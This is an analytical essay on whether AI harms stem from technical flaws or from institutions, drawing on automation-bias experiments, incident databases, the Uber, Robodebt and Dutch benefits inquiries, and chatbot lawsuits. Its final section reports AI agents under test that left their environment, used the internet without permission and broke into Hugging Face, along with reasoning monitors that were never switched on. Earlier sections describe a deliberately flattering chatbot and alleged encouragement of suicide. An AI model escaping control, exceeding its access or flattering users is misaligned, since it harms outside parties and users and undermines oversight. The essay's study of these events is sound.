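Supporters of the human-safety position often propose having a person check the machine's recommendations. The benefits example initially assumed that reviewers cleared 90 per cent of wrong flags, but experiments suggest that this rate was too high.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the rating was correct, and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

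Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers cleared 45.5 per cent of wrong flags, as the very experienced radiologists did. The original model would then leave about 27,000 honest people without payments, compared with 9,900 for the better model even if nobody reviewed its flags. The 45.5 per cent rate comes from a very different job, and radiologists might soon have stopped trusting a real product that was wrong so often. Still, the example shows that the case for human review depends heavily on the share of wrong flags that reviewers clear, which agencies seldom know.

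People also fail to follow good advice. In the Kenyan trial, a panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the model raised when it classified an officer's notes as containing a critical problem. The physicians rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of cases. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5 per cent and partly in another 57.3 per cent. The panel thought that 71.6 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. This may help explain why good advice made so little difference to patients.

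*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded from earlier experiments that people tend to discount accurate advice and rely on inaccurate advice. A later review of research on courts, *Man and machine* (2026), reports more mixed results. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm alone. In a further experiment, judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. The defendant's race is one of the factors that predict when judges depart from such advice in sentencing. But one study found a subset of judges who outperformed the algorithm, so good reviewers could provide real protection if an agency knew who they were.

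A better model may also make its reviewers worse, as in the benefits example. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but, when given a higher-quality one, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". The effect can be hard to see in overall results. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes, though their performance stayed the same. If "yes" means fraud, reviewers could look as competent as before while more of their mistakes fell on honest claimants.

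European law requires human oversight of some AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the provider must make overseers aware of their tendency to defer to machines, although the organisation using the system controls many causes of that tendency, such as staffing and motivation.

These experiments weaken the case for having an official approve or reject a model's output as a safeguard. They don't test liability, bans, or appeals in which claimants can submit evidence, such as a payslip, that neither the model nor the first reviewer had seen. An agency that takes the results seriously would probably spend less on official sign-off and more on letting claimants see and contest their files. It could also add known errors to the reviewers' work to measure how many they catch.

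### Flattery and loneliness

Researchers can also keep the users and the task the same and change only how the chatbot behaves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants recalled a personal problem, told a chatbot their side of the story, and talked with it for eight exchanges. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat some participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". According to the paper, the flattering chatbot made people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on it.

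This study supports the technical-safety position more directly than any of the medical studies. A difference in the AI system's behaviour altered what people intended to do, without any institutional change or user training. A developer can test for flattery before release and reduce it for every user at once. However, the study measured intentions after one conversation, and people do not always act on their intentions. It also does not explain why a company would remove a trait that brings customers back, which depends on incentives and law.

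OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial on emotional reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), explains that the researchers measured loneliness, dependence and problematic use with questionnaires and registered their research questions in advance, which matters because OpenAI was studying its own product.

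Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version of the chatbot they had. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

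In a week-long experiment in the earlier *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins made people feel cared for. The chatbot users were still less lonely than the control group on most days, so the chatbot seems to have helped a little in the short run, but a study without a control group would have overestimated the benefit.

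Both chatbot trials are old by the field's standards, and neither compared a stronger model with a weaker one. They concern chatbot behavior, which a developer can change without making the model more capable.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks largely track a model's general capability. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores just by building a stronger model and announce this as progress on safety.

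Such progress can still be real, since a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. But in the Oxford study, exam questions measured capability and did not predict how users would fare, and a safety benchmark that mostly tracks capability could have the same weakness. Bean and colleagues' method could show whether it does. They ran the benchmark and the human experiment on the same models and checked whether the scores matched. They tested only three models, though, and repeating this for every new release would be slow and expensive. A regulator might reasonably reserve the method for benchmarks that companies use to justify selling a product to the public.

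### Harms that trials miss

Experiments on people are poor at finding rare harms. Google had no safety stops in 98 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent, or 30,000 stops among a million patients. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the model. But Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Suicides like those in the lawsuits over chatbots are also far too rare for a trial of 981 people to measure.

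Trials can end before slow harms appear. The Kenyan researchers followed patients for 14 days, and they acknowledge that officers who rely on automated reasoning could lose their own skills. That loss might take years, and it might go unnoticed until the system went down.

Collective harms are the hardest to detect, because a trial compares people who have a system with people who don't, and some harms fall on both groups. Bean and colleagues mention that developers may have a reason to make chatbots overcautious, which could overload health services with unnecessary visits. Patients who never used a chatbot would face the same delays, so the two groups would look alike. In the benefits example, the data would not include honest people who stop claiming because a neighbour lost her payments. Researchers also cannot randomly assign countries to suffer a loss of control.

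Even a well-run trial of one product may miss harm that occurs elsewhere. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary employee who tells her company's mental health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. One component finds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another, from an outside supplier, classifies her as in crisis, and a language model writes a sympathetic reply. The company also ends up with a formal report about her on file. A trial of the chatbot might find that she felt better afterwards but miss the report.

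## What incident databases and accident inquiries blame for harm

Accident records start with somebody who got hurt, so they can pick up some of the rare and slow harms that trials miss. Public databases cover many cases briefly, while official inquiries cover a few at length. Both identify causes, but a count of how often the system or the institution was at fault would depend heavily on who collected the cases and what they were looking for.

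### How the databases count

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that an incident in the database is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, so inclusion doesn't require proof that the AI caused it. The reports come from the press, academic papers and government investigations. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), editors can link several reports to one incident, and they record similar events as variants of an earlier one.

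The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate AI Incidents Monitor, which also relies on news coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled these two collections with a third, for a total of 9,705 news articles. The collections define harm, risk and incident differently, so their totals can't be compared. Newspapers can also cover one crash for weeks, so the number of articles is not the number of events.

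The MIT incident tracker labels cases that others have collected. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model sorts each incident by cause, intent, stage and type of risk, and scores ten kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Many of the categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which people easily confuse with the tracker. The repository catalogues risks mentioned in documents, so a risk can appear there many times without having hurt anyone.

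The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives these results for the full set of incidents:

| Label | Result |
|---|---|
| Intent | About half were intentional |
| Stage | 2% happened before deployment |
| Largest type of risk | Malicious actors, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Second largest | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Most common purpose of the system | Making deepfake videos |
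| Class under the EU's AI Act | 5% unacceptable, 26% high risk |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the shares with an intentional cause and with a human cause rose. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reported incidents.

The label "human" is very broad, so these trends may not support the human-safety position. According to the AI Incident Database, it covers choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using one improperly. A scammer who clones a voice therefore gets the same label as a manager who approves bad data. The only other choices are "AI" and "other", so coders cannot record an institution as the main cause. Scams could equally be a reason to build models that refuse to imitate real people.

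The number of failures of one kind can also rise while their share of all incidents falls. If a database recorded 50 robustness failures among 100 incidents in one year and 80 among 400 a few years later, their share would drop from 50 to 20 per cent even though their number had risen by 60 per cent.

Other sets of labels lead to other answers. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, available for the same database, has fields for the system's goal, its technology and its technical failure, such as insufficient training data. Its users will mostly find technical causes. Another taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concentrates on who suffered which harm. Labelling is also slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that only 214 incidents then had CSET labels.

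The MIT group says its language model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the group still calls the patterns only indicative. An earlier version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, put 35 per cent of incidents in the EU's high-risk class, compared with 26 per cent now, which is one reason for caution. The share of intentional incidents hardly changed.

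### What never reaches a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition.

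Differences at each filter compound. Suppose that two harms are equally common, but a celebrity deepfake has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of six filters, while a slow loss of income in a remote district has a 50 per cent chance. About 53 per cent of the deepfakes would reach the database, compared with 1.6 per cent of the losses, so the deepfakes would look 34 times as common.

The figures are invented, but the direction of the bias is realistic. The framework rates dramatic, novel harm to vocal, English-speaking, well-resourced people as likely to be recorded, and slow, diffuse harm to marginalised people as unlikely to be. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, also under-records growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion, because these rarely produce a single event that somebody can report. It contains no child's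 own account, since every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

That review assigned one main failure to each incident, normally the one closest to the harm. This rule is practical, but it affects the dispute about governance. If a council buys an unsuitable product, trains nobody to use it and then acts on a wrong output, the rule would probably count the output as the failure and leave the purchase and the missing training out of the statistics.

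Databases probably also undercount some of the incidents that concern the technical side. Only 2 per cent of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened before deployment, but outsiders seldom learn about a laboratory accident unless the developer discloses it, so the figure is weak evidence that testing and training are safe.

Aviation regulators can divide accidents by flights, but nobody has a matching count of how often people use AI. If incidents with image generators rose fourfold while use rose tenfold, each use would be 60 per cent less likely to cause an incident, but an incident database would show only the fourfold rise.

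Incident databases are better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at explaining it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety. One obstacle, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), is that developers hold much of the necessary evidence, such as the instructions they gave to the people who rated a model's answers during training. Official inquiries can often obtain such records, and three inquiries show how much a one-word label leaves out.

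### A pedestrian in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor and camera data.

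The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

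The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

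The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off when driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had detected the emergency. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

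Vasquez had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that seldom fails.

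Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras pointed at operators. People at Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed mid-block, a hazard the software could not handle properly. The test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had sometimes met people crossing there, and their training covered it.

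By law the NTSB does not assign blame, but it does determine probable cause, which in this case was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

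NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her case is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Vasquez could have looked up at any time, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were watching their instruments and got a misleading reading.

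The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the federal road safety agency to require and evaluate safety self-assessments from anyone testing self-driving cars on public roads. It asked Arizona to approve tests only after experts had reviewed the developer's plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish building its safety management system.

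None of the six recommendations covers how software should recognise a pedestrian, partly because Uber had already changed that. Its new version remembered where an object had been, allowed for jaywalkers, braked to reduce the force of a crash and no longer waited a second before braking. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had disabled that system before the crash because the two radar systems might interfere with each other, and its engineers later solved the problem by changing a frequency. The engineering fix had been available, but nobody at Uber had required it before testing on public roads.

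### Averaged incomes in Australia

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a calculation that anyone could do by hand. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare benefits overpaid since 2010–11. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The department spread a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

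The method fails for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the department would conclude that she hid $1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. An expert witness to the later inquiry, writing in The Conversation, notes that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

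The software did this arithmetic correctly. A better formula would not have helped much, because a yearly total contains no information about when somebody earned the money. The department needed other evidence, such as payslips.

The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a report that had called for a royal commission, estimated that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, some of whom it never pursued. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Many told the inquiry that they were afraid when debt collectors contacted them.

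The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled it unlawful, and a settlement of $1.2 billion followed in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), under Catherine Holmes, investigated how it had happened. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents.

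Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces her preface, in which she says she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Witnesses said some officials ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal.

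According to SBS's *Robodebt Commissioner recommends civil and criminal charges* (2023), Holmes found that departmental staff and ministers, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had failed in their duties. In a sealed chapter, she referred individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that she also criticised the offices of the information commissioner and the ombudsman. Australia already had outside bodies that could have intervened, so creating one does not guarantee that it will act.

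Only two of the Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. In these, the Commission asks for a consistent legal framework, a clear way for people to seek review, published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body to audit automated systems. Thirteen recommendations concern government lawyers and their advice. Others cover face-to-face help, debt collection, the ombudsman's powers and the duties of senior officials.

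A supporter of the technical-safety position could fairly say that a simple check would have exposed the method, such as using payslips to compare a few hundred people's real fortnightly incomes with the averages. But the department already had warnings from legal advice and complaints, and nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that officials would have taken a failed test more seriously.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

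The Dutch case involved a model that learned from data, and the inquiries differ in how much they emphasize its role. The AI Incident Database describes the model as a first filter. It scored childcare benefit claims by their risk of being false, and officials then examined the highest-scoring ones.

One of the model's inputs depended on the claimant's nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this use unlawful and discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It reached the same conclusion about officials who looked up nationality themselves when looking for organised fraud, so part of the discrimination did not come from the model. In November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*.

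The authority needed technical access to establish this. In July 2017 the tax service told it that nationality was not a criterion for selecting parents for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the head of the benefits department admitted that the service's answers had been wrong or incomplete. Inspectors visited the offices, questioned staff and examined the computer systems. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that a later analysis by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to face checks.

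Law and administration determined what happened to parents after a check. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes an "all or nothing" approach, under which a parent who made an error could lose the whole allowance. The law had no hardship clause. Under an "80/20" approach, officials acted against whole groups of parents and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding people who had no means of redress. A finding of malice or gross negligence also ruled out a payment plan.

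Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Fines raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though this figure does not show how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

The 2020 committee blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax service and the administrative courts. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) reports that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, apologised for taking such a strict line for so long. The committee's remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so its report says little about the model, which does not mean the committee found the model harmless. Amnesty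 International's *Xenophobic machines* focuses on the algorithm and describes racial profiling.

A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), found that deficiencies in risk-based checking had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also blamed laws that treated mistakes as fraud and budgets that gave agencies a reason to look for fraud where none existed. It recommended abolishing the benefits system, making the government legally accountable for discrimination, and giving more money to legal aid and the data protection authority.

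The findings are consistent if the model influenced who came under suspicion and the law determined the consequences. A fairer model would have spread checks more evenly, but a family could still have lost everything over a small error. If the law had been more lenient, a mistake would have led to a modest repayment, though foreign parents would still have faced more checks.

Remedies also depend on reliable evidence, and compensation for the Dutch benefits scandal has caused further trouble. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. Each of them got €30,000 or more, for a total of at least €600 million. The government had decided to believe parents who said they had never received a warning letter. According to the newspaper's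 sources, the state secretaries (junior ministers) in charge of compensation stopped officials from using records that could have verified this. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

### What the inquiries have in common

In all three cases, somebody in the organisation knew about the danger before most of the harm occurred. Uber's operators had met jaywalkers, Australian officials had legal advice, and Dutch civil servants warned in 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. Kroll and colleagues find the same pattern in the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail. This is good evidence for the human-safety position, because a better test mainly produces another warning, and these organisations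 had not acted on the warnings they already had.

A rough comparison shows how far each kind of improvement might have gone by itself. These are judgments from the facts above, since no inquiry could rerun events:

| Case | Better technology, same institution | Better institution, same technology |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | The car probably brakes in time | A second operator, or a supervised one, probably sees her |
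| Robodebt | Little changes without fortnightly records | Officials ask for payslips, or stop when lawyers object |
| Dutch benefits | Suspicion falls more evenly, but errors still ruin families | Errors cost little, but foreign parents still face more checks |

The institutional remedy helps more in the two welfare cases, but either remedy might have saved Herzberg. This makes sense because the welfare agencies had years to change course, while the Uber car acted within seconds.

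These inquiries are a limited basis for generalising, because governments set them up to study organisations. The Robodebt commission was told to find out who established the scheme, how and why, and the first Dutch committee had to find out what ministers knew. Commissioners given such questions will give answers about people. Governments also rarely call a royal commission over a fault that engineers find and repair within a day.

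Investigators also study organisations that have had a disaster but seldom similar ones that have not. If nine in ten large organisations had a poor safety culture, investigators would find a poor safety culture in all three of these cases 73 per cent of the time, even if culture had no effect on accidents. A fairer test would compare Uber with other companies testing cars on public roads. The NTSB did trace how particular decisions, such as removing the second operator, took away specific protections, which is stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture.

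The systems were also much simpler than today's agents, because each had one narrow task. A single organisation decided how to use each system, so investigators knew whose records to demand, whereas a general-purpose model may pass through several firms before it reaches the person it harms. In the welfare cases, officials also had time to stop a letter or cancel a debt. The Uber crash is the closest of the three to an accident with an agent, because the plan depended on a person noticing a problem and taking over from a machine that was already acting. But Vasquez had only one road to watch, while someone overseeing an agent may have to follow thousands of actions on computers she cannot see.

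## Two recent cases: harmful chatbots and agents that left their test environment

Two recent cases involve systems much closer to today's assistants and agents than Uber's car or the Dutch risk model. In one, people say that chatbots harmed them or their children. In the other, AI agents broke into another company's computers while the agents' developer was testing them. Courts have settled very few facts about the chatbots, and most of the public record of the break-in comes from the developer.

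### Who is suing over chatbots

Families filed the early suits. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, the company agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury ruled on their allegations.

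OpenAI faces many more claims. News Times (2026) reports that the family of a 16-year-old Californian sued in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. By the time Florida sued in June 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of individual suits, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Many of its earlier cases now form a single coordinated proceeding in California.

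In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state accused Character Technologies of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had asked more than a dozen companies for stronger safeguards against flattery and delusional answers.

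Florida then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Newsday, the state claims that they marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not decide whether the state's claims are true.

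Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that the company called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are more like one set of allegations filed eight times than eight independent investigations.

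OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a dangerous product. In its answer to Florida, quoted by Radio Royal, it called ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool used by hundreds of millions of people every day" and said its models had repeatedly urged people to seek help. In October it pointed to its "industry-leading age-specific protections". Those statements could be true even if the plaintiffs are right, because a chatbot that usually urges people to seek help can still fail one of them.

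The number of suits also doesn't reliably show how often chatbots cause such harm. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them. In each case, a court has to use the record of the person's conversations to decide whether the chatbot contributed.

### The model, the product and the company

A chatbot's harm can start with the model's answers, with the product built around the model, or with a decision by the company. Plaintiffs allege faults in all of these. The table suggests what a regulator on either side of the dispute might have required beforehand:

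| | What plaintiffs allege | Technical regulator | Institutional regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's behaviour | It encouraged suicide, violence or delusions | Tests of long conversations with simulated users in distress | A duty to report serious harm and explain its cause |
| Product choices | A human-like manner and weak age checks drew children in | Tests with the persona, memory and filters that customers will have | Limits on human-like features for children |
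| Company decisions | OpenAI rushed releases and ignored warnings | A pass mark that a model must reach before release | A named executive who answers for the release, and protection for staff who object |

The technical tests would have to be long because rare failures add up. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies. A teenager who sends it 50 messages a day for six months gets about 9,000 replies. If each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 59 per cent. A tester who tried a few hundred single questions would probably see no dangerous answers.

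The product can raise or lower that risk. A chatbot with a memory might recognise a crisis sooner because it recalls what the teenager wrote last month, or it might keep returning to the same dark subject. Tests of the model without its memory would not show either effect.

Testing cannot determine who a product is for. The states object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI gave its app, which they say helped create a false impression of safety. A regulator could have asked the company to justify those ratings and show how it checked ages. In its complaint about Character.AI, Kentucky likewise criticises the app's human-like design, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

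Maeda and Buening (2026) also address human-like design. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, they argue that the harm comes from a product that works as its maker wants. A human-like manner encourages people to form attachments, and attached people use the product more, which lets the company extract more value from them. They call the result "harm creep" because the harm grows out of ordinary use as the attachment deepens. They think an account based on "safety" misdescribes this harm as a malfunction or a user's mistake, to be remedied by better engineering or a warning.

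Harmful chatbots are a problem for the idea that a system is safe if it behaves as intended. If the designers intended a chatbot to be a charming companion, and a teenager gives up his friends for it, the chatbot has still worked as intended, so a count of system failures would not include his case.

Maeda and Buening also suggest that safety work can make matters worse. Suppose a developer replaces a blunt refusal with a gentle reply that asks how the user is feeling. The new reply may be safer in that conversation, but it may also make the chatbot a more attractive confidant than a parent or friend. Maeda and Buening call such measures "safety theater" when they reinforce users' attachment to the chatbot and leave users responsible for coping with it.

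The mechanism is plausible, but the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT gives it mixed support. Heavier users were more dependent, but talking about personal matters tended to make people less dependent, the opposite of what harm creep suggests. A gentle reply might also save someone's life.

The argument also fits some allegations better than others. No company intends its chatbot to help a child plan a suicide, so it is fair to call that a "malfunction" that engineers should fix. Engineers can also measure designed features such as flattery, but somebody first has to classify them as hazards. Maeda and Buening want safety measures that take account of harm creep and outside monitoring that limits the company's incentives. Laws on companion chatbots could impose such limits.

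Some of the suits over mass shootings depend on what the company knew. Relatives of victims in Canada allege that OpenAI knew eight months beforehand that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan the shooting and did not warn the police, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

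A legislature could create a duty to warn, but its value would depend on how well the company can tell a threat from a fantasy. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot and 30 of them are planning an attack. If the company's filter catches all 30 but wrongly flags one user in 10,000, the company would also report about 30,000 innocent people to the police, or 1,000 for every real attacker. The Canadian families, by contrast, allege that OpenAI had already identified the danger and that its staff then failed to respond properly.

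### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, hundreds of its agents left their test environment, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation on their own from start to finish.

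OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the hacking tests and advise that the run need not stop |
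| 5 July | Staff find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
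| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

The leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not understand the significance of the agents' earlier behaviour, although another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to the early signs. Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the company had detected the behaviour, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

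OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the agents. They scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but nobody had turned them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident with the benefit of hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The security tool worked on 27 June, but the staff who investigated let the run continue.

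### What outsiders could investigate

OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it found the connection. By then Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so OpenAI's role might have become public anyway. Outsiders had no comparable way to learn about the warnings of May and June, which became public because OpenAI chose to describe them. A company has little reason to invent such embarrassing events, but it can choose how much to disclose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents.

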